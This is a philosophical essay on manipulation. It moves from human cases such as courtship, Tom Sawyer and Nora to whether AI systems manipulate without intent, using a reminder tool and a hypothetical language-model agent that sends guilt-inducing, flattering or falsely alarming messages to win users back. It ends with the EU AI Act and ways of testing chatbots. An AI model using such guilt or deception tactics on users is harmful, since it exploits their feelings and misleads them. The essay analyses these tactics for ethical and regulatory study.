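Sarah Buss argued in 2005 that our obligations not to manipulate or deceive one another have relatively little to do with autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia divides her argument into two parts. The first is that manipulators don't take away the target's choice, and usually depend on her making one. As Martin and Strudler reconstruct the corresponding argument about deception, a person acts autonomously if she makes the choice she sees as justified in the circumstances, and deceiving her doesn't prevent this.

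The second part is that an autonomous person would have no good reason to reject all manipulation, since manipulation and deception are "often quite benign and even valuable". Buss's main example is romantic love. In a passage quoted by Tillman (2025), in *Love and Other Emotions Across Time*, she describes courtships that begin with a sidelong glance and continue with feigned indifference, moonlit walks and carefully chosen music. A man who spent a first date explaining exactly how much he liked the woman and how lonely he had been would be honest, but he probably wouldn't get a second date.

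Martin and Strudler answer the first part with an example that Buss also discusses, Kierkegaard's *Diary of the Seducer*. Johannes deceives Cordelia about his love and his intentions until she falls in love with him, and then abandons her. She chose him wholeheartedly, but she was fundamentally wrong about who he was. They propose that a choice is less autonomous the deeper the factual error behind it, unless the error is the person's own fault or part of a reasonable gamble. On this view, Columbus's error about what lay to the west didn't undermine his autonomy, because he knew that he was taking a gamble.

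By that principle, Cordelia would be just as badly off if she had innocently misunderstood a sincere man, and he would have done nothing wrong. So her error can't fully explain how Johannes wronged her. Martin and Strudler's further point about trust supplies the rest of the explanation. Because Cordelia relied on Johannes to tell her the truth about himself, she entrusted part of her decision to him, and he abused that trust.

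This is a good reply about deception, but it doesn't help with an open guilt trip, where the target knows all the facts. The encyclopedia suggests that pressure short of coercion might also compromise autonomy. Perhaps it does, but a defender of this view needs to say how much is too much, because even a mild reproach exerts some pressure.

The obvious reply to the second part is that an autonomous person can welcome some manipulation and reject the rest. Martin and Strudler contrast Cordelia with Shakespeare's Beatrice and Benedick, who each pretend in *Much Ado About Nothing* to be too hard-hearted for love. Their friends stage conversations for each to overhear, in which they say the other is desperately in love. The friends don't seem to wrong them, partly because both are already bluffing and both want the love that the bluffing is meant to win. Cordelia thought she and Johannes were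 both after love, but he was after something else.

Manne makes a related point about a husband who lights candles for his wife. He appeals to her feelings rather than her reason, but she is open to this, and he should notice if she stops being open to it. By contrast, *Unsavory Seduction and Manipulation* describes a pickup artist who asks a waitress about times when she felt attracted to someone, though she has shown no interest in him, and then uses a form of hypnosis to attach those feelings to his own gestures and touches. Whether or not such techniques work, she hasn't chosen to take part. Courtship may therefore support the importance of autonomy more than Buss allows, since the candles are acceptable because the wife can say no to them.

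One could also deny that courtship involves manipulation. Tillman distinguishes seduction from manipulation by saying that manipulators rely on their victims' ignorance and seek their own advantage. Neither is true of all manipulation, because guilt trips can be obvious and Amélie isn't after any advantage. But he also observes that people enjoy giving up some control, for example when they dance or get drunk. Someone may likewise want to be swept off her feet and be fully aware that she wants it.

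### Tom Sawyer's fence and the terms of a relationship

Noggle writes in *Manipulative Actions* that many of the wrongs people do to friends and loved ones are forms of manipulation, and that people who would never steal from a friend often manipulate one. Yet close relationships seem to permit influence that we would resent from a stranger. In a 2003 paper, Greenspan offers an explanation that fits both facts. She thinks that when manipulation is objectionable, the manipulator has set up unfair terms of social exchange, which she compares to price-fixing.

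Tom Sawyer illustrates Greenspan's point. He pretends to enjoy whitewashing the fence, and his friends catch his enthusiasm and pay to take over. They know what whitewashing involves. Tom has misled them only about how he feels, but this makes the job seem worth more to them, much as a buyer can know exactly what he is getting and still pay a rigged price. Greenspan suggests that the boys might laugh it off, but they would be less amused if he had got a week's work out of them.

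Different relationships allow different kinds of influence. A friend may cheer you up by steering the conversation towards the good things in your life, although telling you what she was doing would spoil the effect. A teacher may hide her doubts about her subject so that beginners will take an interest in it. Greenspan thinks that both are acting within an authority that we give to friends and teachers, and jokingly calls this "maternalism". But if the teacher puts on the same enthusiasm because the college will cancel her course unless ten more students enrol, she is using that authority for a purpose her students never agreed to. Joan's lavish gifts to her relatives go wrong in a similar way, because they act as payment for something the family regards as free.

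Greenspan's account also explains why seeing through a manoeuvre doesn't always make it fair. She describes a boss who presents every unpleasant task as an alternative to something worse he could have assigned. His employees know what he is doing, but they can't say so and have to treat him as a benefactor. Their complaint is that he has made it impossible to discuss the real terms.

But the terms people accept may be unfair. If a couple have always taken it for granted that the husband manages his wife, he can't justify manipulating her by pointing out that this is how their marriage works. So a relationship can make manipulation unobjectionable only if its terms are reasonably fair. Greenspan recognises this problem, which leads her to a different kind of exception.

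### People who cannot act openly

A person with little power may have no honest way to get what she needs. Greenspan calls manipulation "compensatory" when it makes up for an unfairness already in the situation. She has in mind cases like that of Baron's arrogant supervisor, whose staff can't propose anything openly. That unfairness weakens his complaint about being tricked.

Manne suggests this is why we are more forgiving of some fictional women, including Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. Nora has secretly borrowed money to save her husband's life, at a time when a wife couldn't borrow without her husband's consent. To pay it back, she coaxes money out of him by acting the charming spendthrift he takes her for. He has never treated her as an equal, so he can hardly complain that she should have discussed it with him as one.

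Something may still count against what she does. Nora also earns money by copying documents at night, and if that had brought in enough, she would have had a reason to stop coaxing. But that reason might concern her rather than him. Greenspan points out that flattering people can be objectionable because it shows too little self-respect, whether or not it wrongs the person flattered. So the test from the terrorist case, whether the manipulator has a moral reason to prefer another method, needs care, because such a reason doesn't always show that the target has a complaint.

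The exception is also easy to apply too broadly. Being unable to act openly towards one person doesn't justify manipulating everyone else. In *Dangerous Liaisons*, the Marquise de Merteuil explains that she learned to deceive because women had no other way to protect themselves, and Manne quotes the speech with some sympathy. But one of Merteuil's victims is Cécile, a girl just out of a convent who has no power over anybody.

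A person who seems weaker can still have power. Greenspan mentions "the tyranny of the weak", as when someone behaves badly in front of a sympathetic group, so that the target must either put up with it or look like a bully. An employee who bursts into tears whenever a considerate manager raises a mistake may have less authority than she does, but her kindness meant he could have talked to her openly, and he is taking advantage of it instead.

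## Whether an AI system can manipulate without intentions

A million customers have stopped using a company's language-learning app. Nadia, whose job is to win them back, switches on a tool that writes and tests reminders automatically. She asks it only for short, varied messages, and its language model drafts two. One says "Your next lesson takes five minutes and covers ordering food." The other says "You promised yourself you would practise. That was nine days ago." The tool sends each message to 10,000 people. The first gets 400 of them to open the app and the second gets 700, so the tool sends the second to the other 980,000. If they respond at the same rate, 68,600 of them will open the app, 29,400 more than with the first message.

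One of them is Leo, who gave up his lessons when his father fell ill. The message makes him feel so guilty that he leaves his father's bedside and does a lesson on the hospital stairs. If Nadia had written it to make him feel guilty, most people would say she manipulated him. But she never read it, and the tool only compared two numbers, so nobody chose to make him feel that way.

*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, by Klenk, mentions real software that compares two versions of a web page and automatically installs the more successful one, even if it contains a dark pattern, a design that exploits people's weaknesses.

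### Three accounts of one reminder

On Noggle's 1996 definition, nobody manipulated Leo. The tool has no opinion about how guilty he should feel, so it can't be trying to make him feel guiltier than it thinks he should, and Nadia wasn't trying to make him feel anything. A copywriter who wrote the same words, thinking the guilt undeserved, would have manipulated him. Leo may still have been manipulated under Noggle's later definition, influence that works by inducing a mistake, because he missed Spanish lessons to sit with his father and had nothing to feel guilty about.

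Baron's formula requires both an aim and recklessness. Perhaps the tool aims to get people to open the app, in the way that a thermostat aims to keep a room at twenty degrees. But recklessness, as usually defined, means disregarding a risk one has noticed. The tool records only messages, recipients and openings, so it has no information about what Leo is thinking and can't notice the risk that he will give in without making up his own mind. On Baron's account, then, any manipulator here has to be a person.

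The indifference view is easier to apply. Since Klenk understands purpose as function, we can ask what a means of influence is for without asking what anyone intended. For example, the function of a video site's "watch next video" button may be to keep people watching, not to show them any reason to. Similarly, the tool kept the reproachful message because people responded to it, and would have kept it even if it had told them nothing. So the tool is manipulative by function, whatever Nadia intended.

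However, if 700 people had responded to the news about ordering food and only 400 to the reproach, the tool would have kept the news message for the same reason. The indifference view would then seem to imply that the tool manipulated people by telling them what was in their next lesson. Klenk himself warns that generative AI systems might all turn out to be manipulative, in which case the word "manipulative" would no longer separate legitimate uses of them from illegitimate ones.

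He also suggests detecting indifference by comparing what the system produced with what it would have produced if its aim had been to reveal reasons. This test would flag the reproach and pass the message about the lesson, as most people would want. But a system that isn't designed to reveal reasons can pass by luck, whenever the informative message happens to be the popular one. Nadia could do better by copying the fundraiser who rejects misleading photographs before choosing the most profitable of the rest. If the tool discarded every draft that gave people no reason to come back, and only then counted clicks, revealing reasons would be part of the purpose of its selection.

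### Describing influence that nobody intended

The simplest answer is that manipulation doesn't require intention. In a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), the philosopher Sven Nyholm attributes a similar view about deception to Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey. They hold that a technology deceives people if dealing with it leaves them with false ideas, whether or not it can intend anything.

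But people constantly affect one another in ways that look like manipulation from the outside. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* introduces general readers to a 2022 paper by Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson. It describes a case in which another person sets off a sudden desire in Daniel to get drunk and relive the exciting early days of an old relationship. That person has bypassed Daniel's rational decision-making but hasn't manipulated him. Pepp and her co-authors are optimistic that philosophers can revise the intention-free view to cover algorithms but not cases like Daniel's.

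One possible revision would use the fact that the tool selected its message for its effect. The tool would have dropped the reproach if nobody had responded to it, whereas the person in Daniel's story would presumably have behaved the same way if Daniel had felt nothing. Klenk argues instead, in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022), that an injustice can explain why someone's behaviour is manipulated, and that injustices need not involve intentions. This might exclude Daniel's case, if nobody treated him unjustly. But we would have to decide whether the reminder is unjust to Leo before we could say that it manipulated him. Ruth had much the same difficulty with the fruit at eye level.

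The opposite view is that manipulation requires intention, so machines can't manipulate. Jongepier and Klenk report an example from Baron that supports this requirement, in which someone apologises for manipulating a friend and adds "I didn't mean to; I didn't realize I was manipulating you". The apology is strange because it treats manipulation as something a person could do by accident. If technology can't have intentions, it seems to be at most a tool of human manipulators, one that can strengthen their influence but can't make non-manipulative influence manipulative.

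Yet the strange apology would sound normal coming from Nadia's company: "We're sorry that our reminders manipulated you. We hadn't realised they were doing it." A defender of the intent requirement can fairly reply that the company is speaking loosely, as we might when we say that a road sign lied about the distance. But the tool is less like a sign than this comparison suggests, because it replaces reminders that people have stopped believing with ones they will believe.

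Other philosophers accept loose talk of machines manipulating people and ask what it is useful for. Jongepier and Klenk, summarising the chapter by Pepp and her co-authors, describe two options. We can talk as though machines manipulated people without claiming that this is literally true, or we can ask what purpose the concept of manipulation serves. There is little reason to exclude Nadia's tool if we want the concept for warning people about influence they would resent, but the tool is a poor candidate if we want it for picking out someone to blame.

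Nyholm starts from Baron's account of manipulativeness as a vice. He is willing to call a self-driving car a kind of agent because it can get from one place to another without help. But no current technology can act for moral reasons or answer for what it does, as someone with a vice can. He therefore says technologies relate to people in manipulation-like ways, and compares this to a social robot that has the facial expressions of an emotion without the inner experience. He also thinks people and machines can manipulate someone together, with the people setting the goals and the machine sometimes doing most of the manipulating.

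"Manipulation-like" seems an accurate description of the tool, which uses Leo's guilt to get him to act but has no attitude towards him. The term doesn't specify which similarities to manipulation matter. The message feels the same to Leo whoever or whatever chose it. But if he wants to complain, he needs to find someone who could have treated him better, and Nyholm's idea of a team at least gives him a reason to look for the people in it.

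### Intent as planning

Researchers need a way to tell whether a system manipulates its users before there is an agreed theory of machine minds. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines intent by how a system works. Under this definition, a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. The definition is meant to separate what a system does by chance from what it does systematically to get a result, and it makes no claim about whether the system has a mind or any moral status.

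Henry Ashton, who co-wrote the paper, has proposed a more detailed definition based on criminal law. In its most basic version, a system intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. Nadia's tool seems to intend that people open the app. It had two messages to choose from, it counts openings, it can predict that about seven per cent of people will respond, and its score depends on openings. But it doesn't intend Leo to feel guilty, because it can neither observe his guilt nor foresee it. So a machine this simple can meet a weak intent requirement without coming close to meeting Noggle's.

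Carroll and his co-authors consider intent, incentive, covertness and harm as possible parts of a definition of manipulation. A system has an incentive to do something if doing it would increase its reward in training. To find incentives, researchers can draw a diagram with arrows from the system's decisions to its score. If a path runs through some state of the user, the system has an incentive to control that state. In Leo's case, a path runs from the message to his guilt, then to the app, and then to the score. The tool therefore has an incentive to make him feel guilty, although it doesn't intend to. The tool would have had the same incentive if the language model had written only cheerful drafts, but it would never have acted on that incentive. Carroll and his co-authors want to use intent to identify systems that reliably act on their incentives.

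Their reason for hesitating to leave intent out also applies to the tool. During the trial, the tool sent the reproach to 10,000 people to test whether it would work. The tool already had the incentive, and we can suppose that the message was also covert and harmful. A definition based only on incentive, covertness and harm would therefore count even this test as manipulation. Sending the message to everyone else afterwards was not accidental. The first 10,000 people may not care about this difference, since they felt just as guilty, but it matters to anyone who wants to predict what the tool will do next.

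Covertness is harder to apply. Carroll and his co-authors think it is probably necessary for manipulation. They argue that an influence people know about is persuasion if they assent to it and coercion if they don't. Leo's case doesn't seem to fit either description. He can see that the message works by making him feel bad, and he dislikes it but does the lesson anyway, though nobody has coerced him. He doesn't know that the company sent it because it outperformed a more helpful message. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that experts often describe manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without "their full awareness or understanding". That would cover Leo if full understanding includes knowing why he got this message and not another, but few people understand that much about any advertisement they see.

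Whether the message harmed Leo depends on what we compare it with. Carroll and his co-authors discuss a definition on which an action harms someone who would have been better off without it. If the alternative was no message, Leo might have been better off, because he would have stayed with his father. If the alternative was the informative message, he might have ignored that too, and now be glad that something got him started again. The paper points out that choosing the comparison and deciding which changes in a person count as harmful both involve value judgements. A program that puts mathematics exercises in the best order also has an incentive to change what its students believe, and it needs that incentive to be useful.

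Of the four concepts, harm and covertness concern what happens to the user, while incentive concerns how people trained the system. Intent concerns how the two are connected, namely whether the system brings about the effect on the user because of what it stands to gain.

We can easily find out what Nadia's tool intends by reading its code. Ashton's definition refers to a system's objective and its picture of the world, and we can't simply look up either one in a large language model. Carroll and his co-authors add that a system may not use the same concepts as people do, so its planning might change someone's feelings without looking like a plan to do so. They found no consensus on how to measure intent, or on how much of it a definition should require.

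One promising method tests a system from the outside. Zachary Kenton and his colleagues describe agents roughly as systems that would adapt if their actions affected the world differently. Suppose a system switches to flattery when customers learn to ignore its reproaches, then to false alarms about their accounts when flattery fails. We could then reasonably say that the system is pursuing their attention. The same kind of test could show whether Joan had an aim or only a habit. Nadia's tool would fail the test if it ran one trial and then sent the winning message forever.

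### What a language model's words show about its aims

Suppose Nadia replaces the tool with a language-model agent and asks it to bring customers back. It studies the results and writes in its working notes, "Guilt works best on people who set a daily goal. Draft more of these." The old tool could not represent guilt, but the agent apparently can, and it seems to make people feel guilty on purpose.

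*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) compares language models with animals. We can be fairly sure that a dog wants food, so we can work out from its behaviour where it believes the food is. It is much less clear which drives, if any, to attribute to a language model. And if a model that only converses contradicts itself, we have no other actions from which to judge which statement expresses what it believes. The paper suggests that researchers may need to study models in more complex settings, where they also act.

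Nadia's agent does act, so she can compare its notes with the messages it sends. The notes are good evidence that it can describe the connection between guilt and clicks, but they don't by themselves show that this description led to the next reproach. The agent might have sent the reproach anyway and written the explanation as a plausible notebook entry. To test this, Nadia could change the note to say that customers now respond to jokes. If the agent starts sending jokes, its notes seem to be part of its planning. If it keeps sending reproaches, they may be little more than commentary. Notes that didn't mention guilt would prove even less, because the agent could have learned to send reproaches without writing down why. A person's account of her own motives has similar limits.

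Some writers would say that the agent can't intend anything, whatever its notes contain. *AI and World Models* (2026) argues that, strictly speaking, only digital electronics happens inside a language model, so it has no beliefs or preferences. But a full description of a person's brain cells wouldn't mention beliefs either, and people have beliefs. The paper also says that a language model is accurate when it denies having subjective intentions. But if we shouldn't believe a model that claims to have feelings, it is hard to see why its denial should count as evidence.

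*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) considers the claim that a model's words really are about things, because the model produces them by using a link between its internal states and the world. Even if that is true, the model may not be using the link intentionally. A word can refer to guilt without its author meaning anything by it. The paper concludes that there is no strong evidence that AI systems have the intentionality or agency that people attribute to them.

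This is a reason not to say that Nadia's agent intends things as a person does, but it doesn't count against saying that the agent plans, in the sense Carroll and his co-authors use. Even a clear plan to provoke guilt wouldn't meet Noggle's standard. A note with the words "they will feel worse than they should, but more of them will click" would come closest to meeting it, provided that changing the note changed what the agent did.

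### Who manipulated Leo

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which presents an interface for exposing manipulative tactics in language models, treats the AI system itself as the manipulator. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum had instead focused on people in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, where they worried about "the whims of those who build, control, and deploy these systems".

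Sometimes the manipulator is clearly the person using the AI system. If a man asks a chatbot for a message that will make his sister feel guilty about missing his birthday, and then sends it, he manipulates her. The chatbot resembles a friend who helped with the wording, except that a friend would have understood what he was helping to do.

A system can give someone terrible guidance without anybody manipulating her. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (Krook, 2025) mentions a case in which a therapy chatbot gave weight-loss advice to a user with an eating disorder. Krook describes manipulation broadly, as influencing a person's decisions or how she makes them, which would include the advice. But if the chatbot merely performed badly, and neither it nor its makers stood to gain from her losing weight, "dangerous" seems a better word than "manipulative". Krook also says that the risk of manipulation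 is greatest when the two sides have different aims, as when a user wants comfort and the system maximises a company's profits. This fits Leo's case better, because the company wanted him back whatever was going on in his life.

Leo's reminder falls between these cases. A language model wrote it, the tool chose it, Nadia switched the tool on, and another firm may have built and sold the tool. The 700 customers who responded during the trial also helped to select the message. In another chapter that Jongepier and Klenk summarise, Massimiliano Cappuccio, Constantine Sandis and Austin Wyatt argue that manipulation by systems that maximise engagement emerges from the whole arrangement. They see it as more like a collective action than something we can trace to any individual's intentions.

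That is a good description of how the message came to be sent, but these people had very different amounts of control. The 700 customers didn't know they were in a trial, while Nadia could have read both messages in ten seconds.

### When a lack of care is enough

Klenk suggests that someone who uses automated testing may act manipulatively because she is indifferent to the quality of the influence it produces. Carroll and his colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for making their systems safe, however unpredictable the systems become. These claims are separate because a person can be responsible for harm he didn't inflict himself, as when he leaves his gate open and his dog bites the postman. So Nadia might be to blame for what her tool did to Leo without having manipulated him.

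Under Baron's formula, the test is whether Nadia recklessly pursued an aim of the right kind. She has such an aim, since she wants Leo to open the app. Whether she pursued it recklessly depends on what she had noticed.

Suppose she has seen these tools before and suspects that they come to rely on nagging and guilt. She thinks about reading the drafts, but her targets are due on Friday and she decides she would rather not know. She is reckless because she realises that people may give in to pressure without deciding for themselves whether they want a lesson, and she lets the tool run anyway. She can't foresee that this message will make Leo feel guilty, but she doesn't need to, just as the campers didn't need to know which tree would catch fire first. So on Baron's account, she manipulates the people who get the messages, even though she has never thought about them or read what the tool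 wrote.

Suppose instead that this is her first week, and it never occurs to her that a tool for writing reminders could do harm. She ought to have checked, so she is negligent, but Baron's formula doesn't cover negligence. On Klenk's view, she would still be manipulative if she chose automated testing only because it works, which seems too harsh. We can say that her carelessness let a machine treat Leo in a manipulation-like way without accusing her of scheming. But she loses this excuse if Leo writes to complain, and she reads his message and leaves the tool running because the figures are so good. She is then in the same position as Helen when she sees her brother's face and presses on.

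By then, Nadia's state of mind may be worse than reckless. Helen takes a risk with one person when she frightens Mark, but Nadia is sending a reproach to 980,000 people, and she knows that it brings back nearly twice as many as a message that tells them something useful. She can't tell from this what any customer was thinking, and some of the extra 29,400 may have been grateful for the push. But once she has read the message, she can hardly doubt that it is making some people give in to guilt. The Model Penal Code classes practical certainty as knowledge. So an effect that is only a risk with one person can become nearly certain when a system repeats the act often enough.

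The engineers at the firm that built the tool may know that the most successful message is often an unpleasant one, and may have decided against a warning because it would put off buyers. They are reckless about what the tool will do to people like Leo, but they don't care whether he ever opens a language app. They therefore lack the manipulator's aim, like the waiter who says the soup is vegan without knowing. They still seem to be to blame for supplying something they knew could manipulate people, or do something very like it, and this may be worse than anything Nadia did in her first week.

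This leaves a gap in Baron's account. The engineers have noticed the risk and the inexperienced Nadia has the aim, but nobody has both, so on this account nobody manipulates Leo. Nyholm's idea of a team doesn't easily fill the gap, because we can't normally make one guilty mind out of one person's aim and another's knowledge. If I want my neighbour's tree gone, and I use a new weedkiller that only you know will kill it, neither of us has poisoned the tree on purpose.

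Combining one person's knowledge with another's aim is more plausible when both work for an organisation that could easily have brought the two together. An analyst at Nadia's company might read the messages every week and know exactly why they work, while Nadia sees only the totals. Keeping the knowledge and the aim apart by accident would be bad management. But if the directors keep them apart because they suspect what the analyst would say, they have the aim and have noticed the risk, so Baron's formula applies to them.

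## How laws and tests judge persuasive AI systems

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative AI systems regardless of intent. If Leo complained to a European regulator about his reminder, the regulator wouldn't have to show that anyone at Nadia's company meant to manipulate him. Leo would probably still lose, because the ban covers manipulation only if it causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

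*EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* explains the Act's ban on manipulative AI systems clause by clause. The ban applies to companies that put an AI system on the market or into service, and to those that use one. It covers systems that deploy "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The techniques must have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause someone significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. A company that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €35 million or seven per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

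It is still unclear how courts will read these words. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the article authoritatively. The ban took effect in February 2025, and about a year later the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any action under it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since amended the Act to simplify its implementation, so the quotations here are from the 2025 version of the article.

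### "Purposefully" and "the objective, or the effect"

"Purposefully" describes the techniques, so it doesn't require the company to intend manipulation. The European Commission takes the word to cover techniques that are designed to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy, as well as those that "objectively aim" to do so. The Commission expressly includes systems that manipulate without any human intending it. A chatbot might pick up such techniques from its training data, or learn them because the people who train it give it better ratings when it uses them.

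This is close to Klenk's idea of purpose as function, on which Nadia's reproachful reminder had a purpose even though nobody had chosen it.

The guidelines exempt manipulation that is "merely incidental", but only if the provider has taken precautions against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. This is an odd condition to attach to the word "purposefully". If a chatbot frightens a customer by chance, it does so by chance whether or not its makers tested it properly. Their precautions affect whether they are to blame, but not whether the chatbot acted purposefully.

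Lawmakers added the words "or the effect" to the initial proposal so that the ban would also cover systems not intended to modify behaviour, according to another instalment of the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. On the Commission's reading, a company's intent to distort behaviour is sufficient for the ban but not necessary. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a well-being chatbot whose provider wants users to live healthily. The ban applies if the chatbot exploits some users' vulnerabilities and gets them to exercise without rest or water, and this could well give one of them a heart attack, even though the provider intended none of it.

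The article doesn't require people to intend manipulation, but it seems to keep a weak intent requirement for systems. To be covered, a technique that is neither subliminal nor deceptive must still be purposefully manipulative, in the sense that its function is to manipulate. A cheerful reminder that happens to upset one customer doesn't meet this requirement, because upsetting her isn't what the reminder is for.

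EU laws begin with recitals, which explain the articles. The European Commission's *Recital 29*, on manipulation, confirms that a company need not intend to cause significant harm. It also extends the ban to techniques that people notice but "are not able to control or resist". Manipulation under the ban therefore need not be covert, and an open guilt trip could qualify. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, written while Parliament was still amending the text, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) had raised the same difficulty with defining manipulation as covert. They still proposed covertness, along with incentive and intent, as a mark of purposefully manipulative techniques.

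### Where harm comes in

The guidelines list physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. Whether harm is significant depends partly on its severity, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether it can be undone. Leo lost part of an evening with his father. He may regret that for years, but a regulator would probably not call it significant harm unless the reminders had harmed other customers much more seriously.

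This article therefore doesn't prohibit companies from manipulating people if serious harm is unlikely. One of the European Commission's examples is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. The smokers may feel some discomfort, but the health benefits outweigh it. Philosophers who think that manipulation always counts against an act would want to know whether the smokers had agreed to the subliminal messages and whether open encouragement would have worked as well, but the example includes neither detail.

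In another example, an app uses subliminal techniques to teach people a foreign language faster. It tells them about the techniques, and they are free to refuse. The guidelines conclude that this app "is not manipulative". The manipulation in the smoking example is lawful because it does no significant harm, whereas the language app doesn't count as manipulation at all because it is open about its techniques and the learners consent. Under a neutral definition, the language app's techniques would still be manipulative, and the learners' consent would explain why nobody objects to them.

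The guidelines also contrast manipulation with "lawful persuasion", and say that practices which comply with laws on transparency, fairness and individual rights are more likely to count as persuasion. This is partly circular, because whether a chatbot is lawful depends in turn on whether it persuades or manipulates. It isn't completely circular, because the laws in question are mostly other laws, such as those on data protection. But a chatbot can handle a customer's data properly and still frighten her into buying something.

 

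The definition of "informed decision" used by Franklin and colleagues risks a similar circularity. It requires comprehension, accurate information, an understanding of the AI system's influence, and the absence of manipulation. If manipulation is influence that stops people making informed decisions, the definition must drop the last requirement. The other three could still be useful, since one can check whether a customer understood what she was buying without first deciding whether anyone manipulated her.

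Franklin and his co-authors also objected that the draft protected people's behaviour but not their preferences. The article, as the guidelines quote it, still refers to behaviour. A companion chatbot might gradually make a user care less about seeing his friends. By the time he turns down an invitation, he really would rather stay at home, so he may never make a decision that anyone could identify as distorted.

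Cause can be as hard to establish as harm. Krook discusses a Belgian man who died by suicide after six weeks of intensive conversations with a chatbot, which reportedly reinforced his despair about the climate. His widow believes he would still be alive without those conversations. But he was already in despair, and the company presumably wanted his attention and gained nothing from his death. Even if the chatbot's function was to keep him talking, the harm was a by-product. On the Commission's reading, a company may still be in breach if it could reasonably have foreseen such harm and did too little to prevent it.

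### What could stand in for a guilty mind

Criminal law usually requires a guilty mind, or *mens rea*, as well as a bad effect. Krook argues that an AI system has no guilty mind and so "generally will fail a *mens rea* test". He considers several substitutes for this requirement.

The designer's intention is the most obvious substitute. Krook quotes an app-store description of the chatbot Replika, which promises users "an actual emotional connection", and infers that its designers intend users to form one. That seems fair, but intending people to become attached to a product does not amount to intending to manipulate them. Krook therefore also considers indirect intent, using Jeremy Bentham's example of a hunter who shoots at a deer knowing that he is likely to hit the king. Indirect intent resembles knowledge or recklessness in the Model Penal Code, and it is the substitute closest to Baron's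 account. It would apply to Nadia once she has read Leo's complaint and left the tool running.

One could instead look at the user's intention and treat the chatbot as a tool. This works for the man who has a chatbot write a guilt-inducing message to his sister, but not when the user is the target, as Leo was.

Foreseeability, the test for negligence, is a weaker substitute for intent. Krook thinks the AI Act uses it, and calls the Act's reasoning circular because it treats developers as intending whatever they could have foreseen. But he relied on a 2023 draft of the recital. Under the final, narrower version, it may not be possible to assume an intention to distort behaviour when the distortion comes from outside factors that the company could neither foresee nor control. It doesn't follow that companies intend everything foreseeable. A barman can foresee that some of his customers will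 have hangovers without intending them to. The article also covers effects as well as objectives, so applying it doesn't require a broader definition of "intend".

Finally, lawmakers could create offences that require no fault, an idea Krook takes from Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch. Krook notes the worry that this would water down criminal law. It would also leave open the philosophical question of what counts as manipulation, because a state can ban a product without deciding whether it manipulates anyone. Cheong, in *AI Manipulation and Individual Autonomy*, goes further by proposing a definition of AI manipulation that is "intention-agnostic". Any such definition has to exclude people like the one who unwittingly made Daniel want to get drunk.

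### Sunstein's right not to be manipulated

In *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2025) argues for a moral right against manipulation and compares some manipulators to thieves. He is more cautious about a legal right, which could easily be too vague or too broad, and suggests that lawmakers begin by banning the most egregious practices.

The abstract of *Manipulation As Theft* (Sunstein, 2022) gives a Kantian and a welfarist reason for a moral right not to be manipulated. The Kantian reason is that manipulation insults people's dignity and deprives them of agency. The welfarist reason is that it replaces the choices of people who know their own situation with those of outsiders who don't. Leo's case illustrates the welfarist reason. Leo knew that his father was ill, but the tool's only information was that Leo hadn't opened the app for nine days.

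Sunstein's definition in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* doesn't mention intent. He counts what someone says or does as manipulative when it fails to "sufficiently engage or appeal to" other people's ability to reflect and deliberate before they choose. The word "sufficiently" leaves room for a value judgement, much as "appreciably" does in the AI Act. Read literally, the definition would include a lot of harmless influence, such as the smell of vanilla in a house for sale, which helps explain why he wants the law to cover only the worst cases.

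*Preventing Theft* (Sunstein, 2025) compares manipulation to theft in cases that involve trickery. Sunstein points out that people lose time and money when they buy things they wish did not exist. A company that hides a renewal fee takes money from its customers, but it is harder to say what a guilt trip takes. Theft is also normally an intentional crime, so a law based on this comparison would have to settle whose intention counts when software hides the fee.

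### Success, technique and tendency

A company testing whether its chatbot manipulates people can most easily measure how often it succeeds in persuading them. Suppose a pension provider has 1,000 customers talk to a chatbot and another 1,000 read a leaflet. Afterwards, 300 of the first group and 100 of the second increase their contributions. The chatbot is clearly more persuasive, but the figures would be the same whether it answered questions that the leaflet left open or terrified people with stories of destitute pensioners. A chatbot that told clumsy lies and convinced nobody would score zero, though its messages would still be manipulative on any definition that includes failed attempts.

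In terms of the AI Act, this trial shows that some people made a decision they would not otherwise have made, but not that the chatbot impaired their ability to make an informed one. The provider could test for impairment by asking both groups what they had signed up to, what it would cost them and what else they could have done. If the customers who talked to the chatbot contribute more and also understand more, that is evidence against impairment. The provider should be worried if they contribute more but understand less.

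Leo would pass such a quiz, because he understood what he was doing on the hospital stairs. To catch guilt trips, a test has to look at technique. People could read the conversations and mark each false statement, invented deadline or appeal to guilt. False statements are fairly easy to mark, but with guilt and fear, readers have to decide how much would be appropriate. That raises Noggle's question again about whose standard counts, and two careful readers may well disagree.

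Tests also need to distinguish the techniques a chatbot can use from those it tends to use. If a tester tells a chatbot to frighten people and it does, she learns that it can, but she learns little about what it would do for a company that asked only for more sign-ups. To test that, she would ask it only for more sign-ups and count how often it uses fear without being told to. Even a low rate can matter, since one conversation in 200 is 5,000 in a million.

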